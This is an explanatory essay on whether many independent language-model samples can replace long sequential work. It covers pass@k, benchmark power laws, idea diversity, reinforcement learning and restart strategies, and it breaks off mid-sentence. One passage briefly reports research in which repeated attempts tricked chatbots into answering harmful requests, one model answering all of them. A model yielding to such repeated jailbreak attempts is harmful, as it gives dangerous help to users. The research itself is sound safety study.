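# Can massive parallel sampling replace sustained work on one problem?

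## What does it mean to replace long work with many short attempts?

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces a continuation of it. Its output is partly random, so asking a model the same question a thousand times will produce many different answers. This makes it possible to solve a problem by running the model on it many times, checking every answer, and keeping one that is right, which would be hard to arrange with people. This is called *parallel sampling* when no attempt has access to any other. In *sequential work*, each step or attempt builds on the results of earlier ones. A mathematician who spends seven years on a theorem works this way, and so does a model in a single run that lasts for days.

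Anyone with a computing budget has to divide it between long runs and many short attempts. A thousand short runs use roughly as much computing as one run a thousand times longer, and it isn't obvious which will get further. *Depth* is the length of the chain of steps that depend on one another, as distinct from the total amount of work. If breadth (many attempts) can replace depth, a company with enough chips could do years of research in days. Otherwise, some research will take a long time however many chips there are.

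### Why two runs differ

One example is the small puzzle of making 24 from the numbers 4, 7, 8 and 8, using each exactly once, with addition, subtraction, multiplication and division.

A model reads and writes text in *tokens*, units of roughly three quarters of an English word. Given the puzzle, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities. The software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation on the longer text. If token i has score z_i, its probability is

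p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary and T is a setting called the *temperature*. A low temperature piles nearly all the probability onto the top-scoring token, and the runs come out much alike. A high temperature spreads it around.

Suppose the model gives a 40 percent chance to opening with "8 ×" and a 30 percent chance to opening with "4 ×". One random draw decides the opening, and everything afterwards depends on it, so small chance differences early on lead to quite different runs. A run that opened with an 8 now needs a 3 to reach 24, while a run that opened with a 4 needs a 6.

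The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so a single unlikely but necessary step makes the whole answer rare. But unless the software excludes the least likely tokens before sampling, as many systems do, every text that fits in a run has a nonzero chance of appearing, including a proof of any theorem that has a short enough one. Enough samples could therefore find such a proof, so the main question is how many it would take.

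Each attempt is itself sequential, since every token depends on the ones before it. With parallel sampling, a chain of dependent steps can be only as long as one attempt allows.

### Checking, counting and building

A *verifier* is whatever judges an attempt. In research, it may be a test suite, another model, a person, or Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a mathematical proof. For the puzzle, a calculator is almost enough. However, it would accept 8 × (7 − 4), which equals 24 but leaves an 8 unused, so the verifier must also check that every number is used.

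*Pass@k* is the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct. If one run in ten solves the puzzle, pass@1 is 10 percent. If the runs are also independent, pass@10 is about 65 percent, because some batches of ten contain two or three successes and about a third contain none. *Coverage* is the share of problems in a set that at least one attempt solves. If the model gets ten runs at each of a hundred such puzzles, and 60 of the puzzles have at least one successful run, coverage is 60 percent.

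Both figures count a problem as solved when a right answer sits somewhere in the pile, whether or not anyone can pick it out. *Best-of-n* includes the picking: make n attempts and submit the one that a checker or scoring rule ranks highest. With an exact verifier the two come to the same thing. With a rough scoring rule they can come apart badly. Imagine a rule that ranks attempts by how close they get to 24, and a pile with these two in it:

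- 8 × 8 ÷ 4 + 7 = 23
- 4 × 7 × 8 ÷ 8 = 28

The rule submits the 23, but the 28 is nearly a solution. Changing one sign and adding brackets turns it into 4 × (7 − 8 ÷ 8), which is 24. No change of one sign, with or without brackets, turns the 23 into a solution. An attempt with a result close to the target is therefore not always close to a solution, and only someone who goes on working from an attempt benefits from its being close to a solution.

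Sequential work can build on a failed attempt. One attempt produces 8 × (7 − 4), which leaves an 8 unused, so the verifier rejects it. The next attempt multiplies out the bracket to get 8 × 7 − 8 × 4, which uses both 8s. Parallel sampling would have discarded the rejected attempt.

*Hybrid search* combines many short attempts with sustained work. For example, fifty runs go at once, each posts its near misses to a shared list, and the next fifty start from that list. Most of the large AI results of 2026 came from hybrid search, often with *agents*, models that work in a loop with tools such as a code runner. These results are hard to use as evidence for either approach alone, because the parallel runs and the shared list both contributed.

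### Three standards for "replace"

A thousand runs of 10,000 tokens use as many tokens in total as a single run of ten million. The claim that the thousand runs can replace the single run could mean at least three things.

People who say that many short attempts can replace long work might mean that a thousand short runs get the same result as one long run for the same total compute. This is a claim about efficiency, so the compute used by wasted attempts counts toward the total.

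Replacing long work with many short attempts might mean getting *the same result in less calendar time*. Wasted computing matters much less in this case, provided the attempts run in parallel. A laboratory in a hurry might pay for a hundred times the computing to get in a day what one run would deliver in a year. But adding machines cannot shorten the time that a single attempt takes.

Or they might mean *the same result with any amount of compute*. Read literally, this standard gives the trivial "yes" described above. But if a proof needs a hundred choices in a row, and the model makes each of them correctly one time in ten, then only one run in 10^100 succeeds. That is far more runs than there are atoms in the observable universe (around 10^80). The standard is more useful if it only allows an amount of compute that somebody could actually supply.

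The standards are ordered from strictest to weakest. If parallel sampling matches a long run at equal compute, it also takes less calendar time, given enough machines, and if it takes less calendar time, it works at some price. The reverse implications do not hold. An engineer who reports that ten thousand cheap runs solved a hard problem has met the price standard. A critic who replies that one long run would have solved it for a tenth of the money is talking about efficiency, so both can be right.

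### Tao's jumping machines

In *Terence Tao*, a March 2026 interview, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Tao, a Fields medallist at the University of California, Los Angeles, whether AI's recent run of successes in mathematics had reached a plateau. Tao thought it had. He compared open problems to a mountain range in the dark, with walls three, six or fifteen feet high and a few mile-high cliffs. AI tools, he said, are "jumping machines" that can leap two metres, higher than any human, and when people used them, they reached the tops of the low walls. Human mathematicians instead climb, leave markers and look for places to stop partway.

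Later in the conversation, Tao said that the machines can jump and fail repeatedly, but cannot make a small jump, "reach some handhold, stay there", help others up to it and jump again from there. He contrasted this with two mathematicians in a room, who test an idea, modify it when it fails, and in time have a map of what works and what doesn't. An AI that starts a new session has forgotten the last one. He concluded, "They excel at breadth, and humans excel at depth, human experts at least." He wanted science to reorganise around this, with AI sweeping broad classes of problems and human experts taking the "islands of difficulty" left over, though he hoped systems would eventually have both abilities.

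Parallel attempts by definition keep nothing from one another, so they cannot build on partial progress. The only open question is how many problems can be solved in a single attempt. The claim that AI systems are bad at using partial progress, however, described the models of early 2026. Better models could change that, as could software that carries notes from one session to the next, but independent attempts would still be unable to build on earlier ones.

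Models have since solved harder problems. On September 11, Tao (2026), in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, published a declaration in which 25 Fields medallists, including himself, accept that models "can solve major outstanding problems in many fields of mathematics". The AI solution of the Navier–Stokes problem had come three days earlier (Quanta Magazine, *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, 2026). A related, AI-assisted proof about fluids by Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster started from earlier progress. Tao (2026) wrote that it pushed forward an approach that two other mathematicians, Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, had developed.

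In *Math 2.0*, his slides for a public lecture in October, Tao (2026) says that enough computing now solves many open problems in a fairly short time, but that most problems at the frontier remain unsolved "even with massive computational expenditure". The second point bears on the price standard, since people have spent the money without solving these problems. It would matter more if we knew how much of the money went to independent attempts and how much to long runs.

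In March Tao had also told Patel that "fully autonomous, one-shot approaches" were wrong for problems like the Riemann hypothesis, but that he could imagine smart humans solving one with extremely powerful AI tools. Alpöge proved that hypothesis in November with an internal AI model, which fits the forecast fairly well. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, called the proof "enormous" and expected it to take some time to digest.

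The word "result" is also ambiguous. AI can give answers "without any understanding of where the answers come from", Tao told Green in *Meet the 'Mozart of maths'* (2026). A lucky sample is as good as seven years' labour if the result is a proof that Lean accepts, but if the result is what mathematicians learn on the way, the sample provides at most the raw material for that understanding. Tao expects people to take giant computer-checked proofs apart, lemma by lemma, and find the ideas in them.

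Other mathematicians disagree about how deep the machines' work now goes. Frank Calegari (2026), in *Mathematics has changed. Let’s act like it*, wrote that the more than 700 papers OpenAI released on October 6 included groundbreaking work across many areas but made "barely a dent" on the general problems of the Langlands program, a large set of conjectures linking number theory to other fields. Tao's distinction would predict roughly this. The computer scientist Amit Sahai (2026), in *We’re gonna need a lot more mathematicians*, reported in September that the systems he had used were producing "beautiful new ideas", well beyond the quick execution of arguments a strong researcher would already understand. This is hard to reconcile with machines that only make many short attempts. But a beautiful idea may be the one kept after a thousand others were discarded, so Sahai's testimony doesn't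 settle whether short attempts or sustained work produced it.

### The case for many attempts

The argument for many short attempts begins with the fact that only one has to succeed. If 999 proofs are wrong and one is right, Lean rejects the 999 and the theorem is still proved. A person can lose seven years to a mistaken approach, whereas a failed run loses an hour, during which other runs are trying other approaches. Tao himself says that AI has driven the cost of generating ideas down to almost zero. Copies of a model also do not tire or grow attached to a method because they have spent years on it.

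Patel, an interviewer rather than a researcher, made a version of this argument to Tao. He said that once AI reaches a given level, it can solve every problem at that level at the same time, whereas nobody can make a million copies of Terence Tao and have each spend a hundred years researching a different problem. Tao agreed. But each copy in this example works for a hundred years, so the example gives no reason to think that a million short attempts could replace one long one.

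His other example, Johannes Kepler, comes closer. He suggested that Kepler was "a high-temperature LLM" (a large language model with the randomness turned up). Kepler spent some twenty years testing relationships between the planets, many of them absurd, against the astronomer Tycho Brahe's precise observations, until he found one that fitted, the law relating the length of a planet's year to its distance from the Sun. If his guesses were independent, a thousand Keplers working in parallel could have finished in about a week.

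Tao's account suggests that only part of Kepler's work could have been done as many short attempts. Kepler began with a theory that nested the orbits in the five Platonic solids. It was off from Brahe's data by about 10 percent, and fudging the circles didn't help. He then worked for years to extract the actual orbits from the data, and only then could he see that they were ellipses. His law about the length of a planet's year came a decade later, when he had worked out the outermost planets, and amounted to fitting a curve through six points. A thousand people could have split up the curve-fitting, but only after somebody had the six points.

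Tao added that guessing needs an equal amount of verification. Johann Bode, a later astronomer, similarly fitted a curve to the planets' distances. Uranus and the asteroid Ceres were found where his rule predicted, but Neptune was not. With only six data points, some curve will fit if enough are tried. The advantage of making many attempts is therefore greatest when the verifier is exact, as Lean is, and shrinks as the verifier gets worse.

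Even with a perfect verifier, a low success rate across many problems doesn't tell you whether more attempts at one problem will help. Tao told Patel that in systematic sweeps of open problems AI tools succeed maybe 1 or 2 percent of the time, and that "they can buy scale, and you just pick the winners". Suppose the rate is 1 percent. If each run has a 1 percent chance of solving any given problem, 300 independent runs at one problem have about a 95 percent chance of solving it at least once. But if every run solves the same one problem in a hundred and none solves the other 99, a second run at any of them is a waste of money.

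## How does the chance of success grow with more attempts?

Three hundred runs at one problem are worth paying for only if each run has some chance, p, of solving it. One run fails with probability 1 − p. Independent runs do not affect one another, so the probability that k of them all fail is (1 − p) multiplied by itself k times. The probability that at least one succeeds is whatever is left:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

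If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p = 0.001, a thousand attempts all fail with probability 0.999^1000, or about 0.37, so at least one succeeds about 63 percent of the time. If p is one in a million, at least one of the thousand succeeds about 0.1 percent of the time.

As long as k is much smaller than 1/p, pass@k is roughly k × p, so doubling the attempts roughly doubles the chance of success. The chance is about 63 percent at k = 1/p and about 95 percent at k = 3/p, after which more attempts add very little. For a problem with p = 0.001, the chance rises from about 10 percent at 100 attempts to near certainty at 10,000. If p is one in a million, the same rise happens between 100,000 and 10 million attempts.

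Nobody knows p beforehand for an unsolved problem, and failures reveal little about it. A thousand failures in a row make it unlikely that p is above 0.3 percent, but they would be unsurprising whether p were one in 5,000 or one in a billion. Another 15,000 attempts would very probably solve the problem in the first case and almost certainly fail in the second.

The formula also holds for only one problem at a time. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (Roberts, Cho and colleagues, 2026) points out that using the average success rate of a set of problems in the formula overstates coverage. Suppose half the problems in a set have p = 0.2 and the other half have p = 0, so the average is 0.1. The formula with p = 0.1 gives 65 percent after ten attempts and almost 100 percent after a hundred. The true coverage is 45 percent after ten attempts and never exceeds 50 percent. Tao's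 figure of 1 or 2 percent for open problems is an average of this kind.

### Ten thousand tries per problem

Most later work on repeated sampling starts from Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, who gave models up to 10,000 independent tries at each problem. They used five sets of problems:

- GSM8K, grade-school word problems
- MATH, harder word problems
- MiniF2F-MATH, theorems to prove in Lean
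- CodeContests, problems from programming competitions
- SWE-bench Lite, real issues from software projects on GitHub

They estimated the whole curve from one batch of N samples per problem. For each problem, they counted the C correct samples and calculated the chance that k samples picked at random from the N would include at least one correct one, which is 1 − (N − C choose k) / (N choose k). They then averaged this chance over the problems.

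Coverage rose smoothly on all five tasks, in several cases over four orders of magnitude in the number of samples. The best-known result is on SWE-bench Lite, where DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, an open model, solved 15.9 percent of the issues with one attempt and 56 percent with 250. The best system at the time solved 43 percent in a single attempt, using stronger models. Each attempt was a full session in which the model used software tools to search and edit a codebase, so the result includes some sequential work.

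The gains were largest for weak models. Gemma-2B, with two billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), solved 0.02 percent of the CodeContests problems with one sample and 7.1 percent with 10,000. The smaller Pythia-160M went from solving 0.27 percent of the MATH problems to 57 percent. Lucky guesses may account for some of that, since only the final answer had to be right. Brown and colleagues checked for guessing with a larger model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on the grade-school problems. They read 105 of its solutions that ended in the right answer and found the reasoning sound in more than 90 percent. On CodeContests, where guessing is much harder, no Pythia model solved any problems in 10,000 tries.

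Several attempts with a cheap model could also solve more issues than one attempt with an expensive model, at a lower total cost. Five attempts per issue with the DeepSeek model solved 29.6 percent of SWE-bench Lite for $10.80 in total. A single attempt per issue solved 24 percent for $39 with GPT-4o and 26.7 percent for $51 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Brown and colleagues did not compare the repeated attempts with one long run by the same model. They kept all attempts isolated from each other, but suggested that letting later attempts see earlier ones might help.

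The models are now more than two years old, and later work has changed how people interpret the curves. Roberts and colleagues asked what kind of model a company should train if it knows users will sample repeatedly. A model with N parameters needs about 2N arithmetic operations per token, so a fixed amount of compute allows twice as many attempts from a model half the size. They fitted their formulas to 106 models and concluded that models meant for repeated sampling should be smaller and trained on far more text than the usual rule of about 20 tokens per parameter. All 106 had fewer than a billion parameters and were tested on simple tasks, so the result is a weak guide to research problems.

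### Where the power law comes from

Brown and colleagues found that coverage c after k attempts often followed the curve log(c) ≈ a × k^(−b), with a negative and b positive. Once coverage is high, the share of problems still unsolved shrinks in proportion to k^(−b), a *power law*. For example, if b = 0.3, making ten times as many attempts halves the unsolved share.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, noticed that the power law is odd, because on any single problem the chance that all k attempts fail is (1 − p)^k, which falls exponentially. If each attempt has a success probability of p = 0.01, the chance of total failure is 37 percent after a hundred attempts and 0.004 percent after a thousand. That tenfold increase in attempts divides the chance of failure by about 8,500, whereas the power law would only have halved it.

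This happens because a benchmark mixes problems with very different values of p. The table shows the chance of solving each of four imaginary problems and the average of those chances.

| Attempts | p = 0.1 | p = 0.01 | p = 0.001 | p = 0.0001 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 3% |
| 10 | 65% | 10% | 1% | 0.1% | 19% |
| 100 | ~100% | 63% | 10% | 1% | 43% |
| 1,000 | ~100% | ~100% | 63% | 10% | 68% |
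| 10,000 | ~100% | ~100% | ~100% | 63% | 91% |

As the number of attempts grows, the chance of solving any one problem rises quite suddenly from low to nearly certain. Harder problems need more attempts before this happens, so the average success rate across problems rises steadily, by around 25 percentage points for each tenfold increase in attempts.

For a large benchmark, let f(p) be the density of problems with success rate p. The average chance of total failure after k attempts is

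∫ (1 − p)^k f(p) dp

When k is large, only problems with very small p contribute to this integral, and for them (1 − p)^k is close to e^(−pk). Suppose that near zero the density behaves like C × p^(b−1), where C is a constant. Substituting u = pk gives

∫ e^(−pk) C p^(b−1) dp = C k^(−b) ∫ e^(−u) u^(b−1) du = C Γ(b) k^(−b)

The last integral, written Γ(b), does not depend on k, so the failure rate falls as k^(−b). k attempts solve most of the problems whose p is well above 1/k, and the power law describes how the number of problems below 1/k shrinks as k grows. If these problems are spread evenly near zero, b = 1 and ten times the attempts remove nine tenths of the failures, but if they are concentrated towards zero, b is smaller and progress is slower. Schaeffer and colleagues also proved the converse, that under mild conditions a benchmark that follows a power law must have this concentration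 of problems near p = 0.

They tested this explanation on the Pythia models' answers to 128 MATH problems and on attempts to trick chatbots into answering 159 harmful requests. For each problem or request, the failure rate fell exponentially with more attempts, as predicted. For one chatbot, Llama 3 8B, the average failure rate fell faster than any power law. It was also the only chatbot that answered every harmful request within the allowed number of attempts, so it had no very hard cases to slow the average down.

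The power law therefore largely reflects which problems are in the benchmark. Schaeffer and colleagues suspect that benchmark designers deliberately choose a spread of difficulties, and that researchers prefer to publish tidy curves. An open problem in mathematics has its own value of p, which can't be worked out from a benchmark's smooth curve. If the model has no realistic chance on some of the benchmark's problems, coverage levels off below 100 percent. For the Pythia models on CodeContests, it stayed at zero.

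This also means that most of the samples go to problems that did not need them. *On the Overscaling Curse of Parallel Thinking* (Wang, Zhang and Wang, 2026) compared the number of samples that gave the best accuracy over a whole dataset with the number that each problem needed. In 79 of 84 combinations of model, dataset and way of choosing an answer, the average problem needed fewer samples than this common budget, and in 78 of those it needed less than half. For one small model on MATH problems, with a perfect verifier, the average problem needed 3 percent of the budget. A few hard problems had raised the budget for all the others. A laboratory could save many samples by stopping early on easy problems, but someone with only one problem, and a hard one, could not save samples this way.

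### Many samples, few ideas

Samples from one prompt are statistically independent, meaning the result of one does not change the odds for the next. But they all come from the same probability distribution, so an idea that is likely in one sample is likely in every sample.

The pass@k formula can also be used to calculate the expected number of different approaches in a set of samples. If a model takes approach i with probability q_i, that approach appears at least once in n samples with probability 1 − (1 − q_i)^n, and the expected number is the sum of these probabilities over all approaches. For example, suppose a model divides 99 percent of its attempts equally among three approaches and the remaining 1 percent equally among a hundred others. Ten samples would contain about three different approaches, a thousand would contain 12 or 13, and ten thousand would contain about 66.

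The formula still holds despite this repetition, because p already reflects it. If only one of the hundred neglected approaches can work, p is at most one in 10,000, however well the model carries out that approach.

*Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024) found a similar pattern with research ideas. The plan was to have a model generate a vast number of ideas and keep the best. But as the model produced more batches, the share of ideas that did not duplicate earlier ones kept falling, and the total number of distinct ideas eventually levelled off. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) points out that scoring ideas one at a time would not reveal this repetition, because a thousand ideas may each count as new against the literature and still follow a handful of templates.

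Different models also give similar responses. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave a range of models 100 open-ended requests and collected 50 responses to each request from each model. They converted each response into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured how closely the vectors aligned, with 1 meaning they point in the same direction. In 79 percent of cases, the average similarity among one model's 50 responses was above 0.8. The average similarity between different models' responses ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. For example, when asked for a metaphor about time, the models mostly wrote that time is a river.

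Researchers disagree about how much of this is real repetition. *Artificial Hivemind* compares its scores with those for responses to unrelated requests, which are between 0.1 and 0.2, though the current version of the paper calls that only a reference for the scale. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) instead used pairs of responses that answered the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs score about 0.7, and 20 to 32 percent of them score above 0.8. The pairs in *Artificial Hivemind* scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some repetition remains, but much less than the original comparison implied. Nobody has measured how varied people's answers to the same requests would be.

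The critics' count of metaphors is more useful here than either set of similarity scores. Among 750 metaphors about time from 15 models, 80.5 percent used a river, and the rest included sculptors, pickpockets, glaciers and rarer images. With a distribution like this, more samples keep turning up new ideas, but each new idea tends to take more samples to find than the last. Rewording the request, for instance by telling the model that it is a poet known for startling imagery, made the responses more varied by the numerical measures and the most common idea less dominant. The effective number of different ideas rose from 3.3 to 4.0, but that change could easily be chance.

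Scientific hypotheses show the same narrowness. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) used a score that can be read as the number of distinct items in a set. Ten hypotheses from one model about the same scientific paper scored about 2.9. Ten from ten different models, again about the same paper, scored only 3.6. The score runs low even for varied sets, since ten hypotheses about ten different papers scored only 6.5, but this is still well above the scores for a single paper.

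Changing the prompt may help more than drawing more samples. *Blind Variation, Selective Retention* (2026) found that detailed information about a task can anchor a model to familiar mechanisms, and that withholding some of it while the model generates ideas makes creative proposals more likely. In the formula, a better prompt raises p, whereas more samples raise only k. A prompt that raises p from one in a million to one in a thousand has about the same effect as drawing a thousand times as many samples.

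### Does reinforcement learning narrow the range?

Training also changes p. After a model has learned to continue text, developers usually train it further with *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*. The model tries a problem several times, a program checks the answers, and the training makes whatever led to correct answers more likely. The model before this stage is called the base model.

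Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models solved more problems with one attempt at each, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 percent more of the problems than its trained version when both had 128 attempts at each problem.

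A made-up case with two problems shows how this can happen. Training raises p from 0.3 to 0.8 on the easier problem but lowers it from 0.01 to 0.0001 on the harder one. The average success rate on one attempt rises from about 16 to 40 percent. With 256 attempts, the average falls from about 96 to 51 percent, because the harder problem is now rarely solved, even with that many attempts.

Yue and colleagues concluded that the training brings out solutions the base model could already produce and teaches no new ones. On one competition, the base model solved nearly every problem that the trained model solved, and others besides. The base model also assigned high probability to the trained model's solutions, though they tested this on only two problems. To check whether the base model was guessing, they read the reasoning behind its right answers to the hardest problems. On GSM8K, it had at least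 one sound solution to 24 of the 25 hardest problems it solved. The trained model's lower randomness does not fully explain why it solved fewer problems, since raising its temperature did not close the gap.

Some later results agree. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports an experiment, costing about three dollars, in which training raised a 14-billion-parameter model's one-attempt score by 2.1 points but lowered its score at 64 attempts from 66.7 to 63.3 percent. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) found that training changed models' final output probabilities more than their internal representations of arithmetic errors.

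Other researchers accept the fall in coverage but not the conclusion. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, followed individual problems through the training of a 7-billion-parameter model. Some problems that the base model had failed 256 times became solvable, but a larger number became unsolvable, so the fall in the total hid the gains. A few of the apparent gains could be luck. If the base model has a 1 in 500 chance of solving a problem on each attempt, it will fail 256 times in a row more often than not, and it then has a 40 percent chance of solving the problem in the next 256 attempts without any training.

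Their explanation starts from the usual practice of trying each training problem eight times. One success in eight suggests that p is around 1/8, which makes the chance of 256 straight failures about 10^(−15). Further training on the problem can't improve its result at 256 attempts, but it keeps concentrating probability on the solutions that were already most likely. Between the fifth and the twentieth pass through the training problems, the one-attempt score on two benchmarks rose only from 37.3 to 37.7 percent, while the score at 256 attempts fell from 75.2 to 70.6 percent.

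When Chen and colleagues trained a model only on problems with no success in eight tries, it beat its base version at 256 attempts on difficult benchmarks. This is better evidence than tracking single problems, because the experiment changed the suspected cause and the effect went away. The full method they built on this idea produced uneven gains. It raised the score on AIME 2025, a high-school competition, from 53.3 to 63.3 percent, or three more problems out of 30, but finished within half a point of the base model on the other three benchmarks.

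Learning from problems that the model always fails is also awkward. A common method scores each attempt by comparing its reward with the average of its group:

advantage = (reward − group average) / (group standard deviation + a small constant)

If every attempt fails, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. Chen and colleagues avoided this by scoring each failure as −1 without comparing it with the average, which pushes the model away from whatever it tried. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, added a teacher. In each of three rounds, they found problems at the limit of the model's ability, wrote guided solutions to 20 of them, and trained the model on those before returning to reinforcement learning. Across five models, this raised the score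 at 256 attempts by 9.8 points over the base models. Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points, a much smaller loss than on Minerva.

The result fits Yue and colleagues' view better than the paper's title suggests, because the teacher's solutions came from outside the model. Yue and colleagues had found that training on a stronger model's solutions widens the range of problems a model can solve. The disagreement is about whether reinforcement learning can widen that range without a teacher's solutions. Chen and colleagues' experiments suggest that it can, a little, if the training concentrates on problems the model has not yet solved. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, a survey from February 2026, takes a similar position, that the training sharpens what a model can already do and may produce something new near the edge of its competence.

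These experiments used models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, trained mostly on mathematics problems with known answers, so we can't tell from them how much range a leading company's model has lost or gained. But they give anyone buying many samples reason to be careful, because the model with the best score on one attempt may be the wrong one to run ten thousand times.

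## When is one long attempt worth more than many short ones?

The pass@k formula assumes a fixed length for each attempt. But someone with a hundred hours of computing can run a hundred one-hour attempts, a single hundred-hour attempt, or anything in between. The best choice depends on how the chance of success changes as an attempt goes on.

The *hazard rate* is the chance that an attempt succeeds in the next hour, given no success so far. Suppose it is 1 percent, however long the attempt has been running. By the pass@k formula, a hundred one-hour attempts all fail about 37 percent of the time. A single hundred-hour attempt also has a hundred 1 percent chances to succeed, so it fails equally often. When the hazard rate is constant, k attempts of length t have the same chance of producing a success as one attempt of length kt.

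One long attempt is worth more than many short ones when the hazard rate, the chance that an unfinished attempt succeeds in the next hour, rises over time. This can happen when work accumulates, and short attempts then end before the hours when success is most likely. If the hazard rate falls instead, the first hour is the most promising, so it is better to start again than to continue.

The general comparison uses H(t), the hazard rate added up from the start of an attempt to time t. An attempt has probability exp(−H(t)) of not succeeding by time t, so k attempts of length t all fail with probability exp(−k × H(t)). One attempt of length kt fails with probability exp(−H(kt)), so it is more likely to succeed than the k short attempts when H(kt) is greater than k × H(t).

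A common model for waiting times, the Weibull distribution, covers all three cases with one formula. The chance of no success by time t is

exp(−(t/s)^c)

where s sets the timescale and c sets the shape. The hazard rate is (c/s)(t/s)^(c−1), which rises if c is above 1 and falls if c is below 1. The table compares one attempt of length s with a hundred attempts of length s/100.

| c | Hazard rate | One long attempt succeeds | At least one of 100 short attempts succeeds | Short attempts needed to match the long one |
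|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | rises | 63% | 1% | 10,000 |
| 1 | constant | 63% | 63% | 100 |
| 0.5 | falls | 63% | 99.995% | 10 |

The number in the last column is 100^c. With c = 2, matching the long attempt takes 10,000 short ones, which use a hundred times as much computing. Parallel sampling therefore fails the efficiency standard, but a laboratory with 10,000 machines would still get its result in a hundredth of the time. With c = 5, matching the long attempt would take ten billion short ones, which is too many to be practical.

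Running many short attempts doesn't help if they all stop before success is possible. *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer* (Jain and Vedam, 2026) describes two extreme cases. If every attempt needs one step more than the cutoff allows, an uninterrupted run always succeeds and the shortened runs never do. If each attempt either succeeds exactly at the cutoff or never succeeds, any work past the cutoff is wasted, and several short runs are better than one long one. Recommending a single cutoff for all problems therefore requires an assumption about how long success takes.

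### Searches that get stuck

Computer scientists knew of falling hazard rates long before language models. In *Heavy-Tailed Phenomena in Satisfiability and Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (2000), Gomes, Selman and colleagues studied backtracking programs, which solve problems such as school timetables by filling in one variable at a time and going back to change an earlier choice when they reach a contradiction. The researchers made one such program choose at random between options that looked about equally good, and ran it 10,000 times on the same timetable. It found a solution within 1,000 backtracks in 80 percent of the runs, but 5 percent still had none after a million.

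This is a *heavy-tailed* distribution. The chance that a run lasts longer than x falls only as x^(−α), with α below 2, so the hazard rate is α/x and halves each time the run doubles in length. On another of their puzzles, the median run needed one backtrack, but the average never settled as they added runs, because occasional runs needed an enormous number of backtracks.

Their explanation is that a few critical variables largely determine the rest. In a timetable, for example, once the awkward classes have their slots, the others are easy to schedule. A run that places the awkward classes correctly at the start finishes quickly, but one that makes a bad early choice can go through an exponential number of arrangements of the easy classes, none of which can work.

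The remedy is to give up early and start again with new random choices. The next table gives results for a problem about moving packages by truck and aeroplane.

| Backtracks allowed per run | Share of runs that succeed | Average total backtracks to a solution |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.003% | 147,816 |
| 8 | 0.16% | 5,509 |
| 16 | 0.9% | 1,861 |
| 32 | 1.4% | 2,405 |
| 250 | 1.8% | 13,456 |
| 128,000 | 32% | 307,550 |

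The hazard rate here rises and then falls. Going from 4 backtracks to 16 makes each run four times as long and 300 times as likely to succeed, so the longer runs produce far more successes for the same total work. Going from 16 to 250 makes a run about 16 times as long but only twice as likely to succeed. Runs of intermediate length are therefore best, and someone who had compared only 4 with 16 would have wrongly concluded that runs of 128,000 backtracks were better still.

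The original program took 108 minutes to solve this problem, and restarts cut that to 95 seconds. On a circuit-design problem, restarts cut the time from over 24 hours to 165 seconds. On a block-stacking problem, where Gomes and colleagues saw no sign of a heavy tail, they cut it only from 30 minutes to 23.

Restarts on one machine and parallel attempts on many have the same chance of success for the same total work. The parallel attempts finish sooner, and the speedup can exceed the number of machines. In the Weibull model, k machines reach the first success k^(1/c) times sooner than one, so a hundred machines are 10,000 times as fast when c = 0.5 but only ten times as fast when c = 2. People who run hard searches in parallel do sometimes see speedups larger than the number of machines, and Gomes and colleagues suggest this happens because an unusual number of runs are very short.

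Heavy tails also occur outside backtracking. In 2021, Wörz and Lorenz reported evidence of long-tailed run times in local search, which starts from a complete guess and repairs it piece by piece. With a long tail, the chance that a run will finish within any fixed additional time shrinks towards zero as the run goes on. They also proved that restarts help algorithms with long-tailed run times.

Choosing a good cutoff takes knowledge that nobody has for a new problem. Luby, Sinclair and Zuckerman worked out in 1993 what to do without it. If the distribution of run times is known, the best strategy is to restart at the same cutoff every time. If it is unknown, they proposed runs of length

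1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 8, ...

where each completed pair of runs of one length leads to a run twice as long. The first 15 runs give eight units of time to each of the four lengths, so whichever length suits the problem gets an equal share. If the best strategy would take an expected time M, this one takes at most a constant times M log M, and *Faster Motion Planning via Restarts* (2025) notes that no strategy can improve on that in the worst case. The guarantee assumes unlimited time, though, and Gomes and colleagues found the schedule often too slow in practice.

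### Should a model continue or start again?

For language models, much depends on which part of the work takes the time. Hasan, Jain and Samin (2026), in *When Does Longer Reasoning Help?*, divide a proof into discovery, which means finding a strategy that can work, and execution, which means turning it into a full proof. They measure time in blocks of 200,000 tokens. Let α be the chance of discovering a strategy in each block, and ε(j) the chance of completing the proof within j blocks, counting the block of discovery. The chance of a proof within K blocks is then

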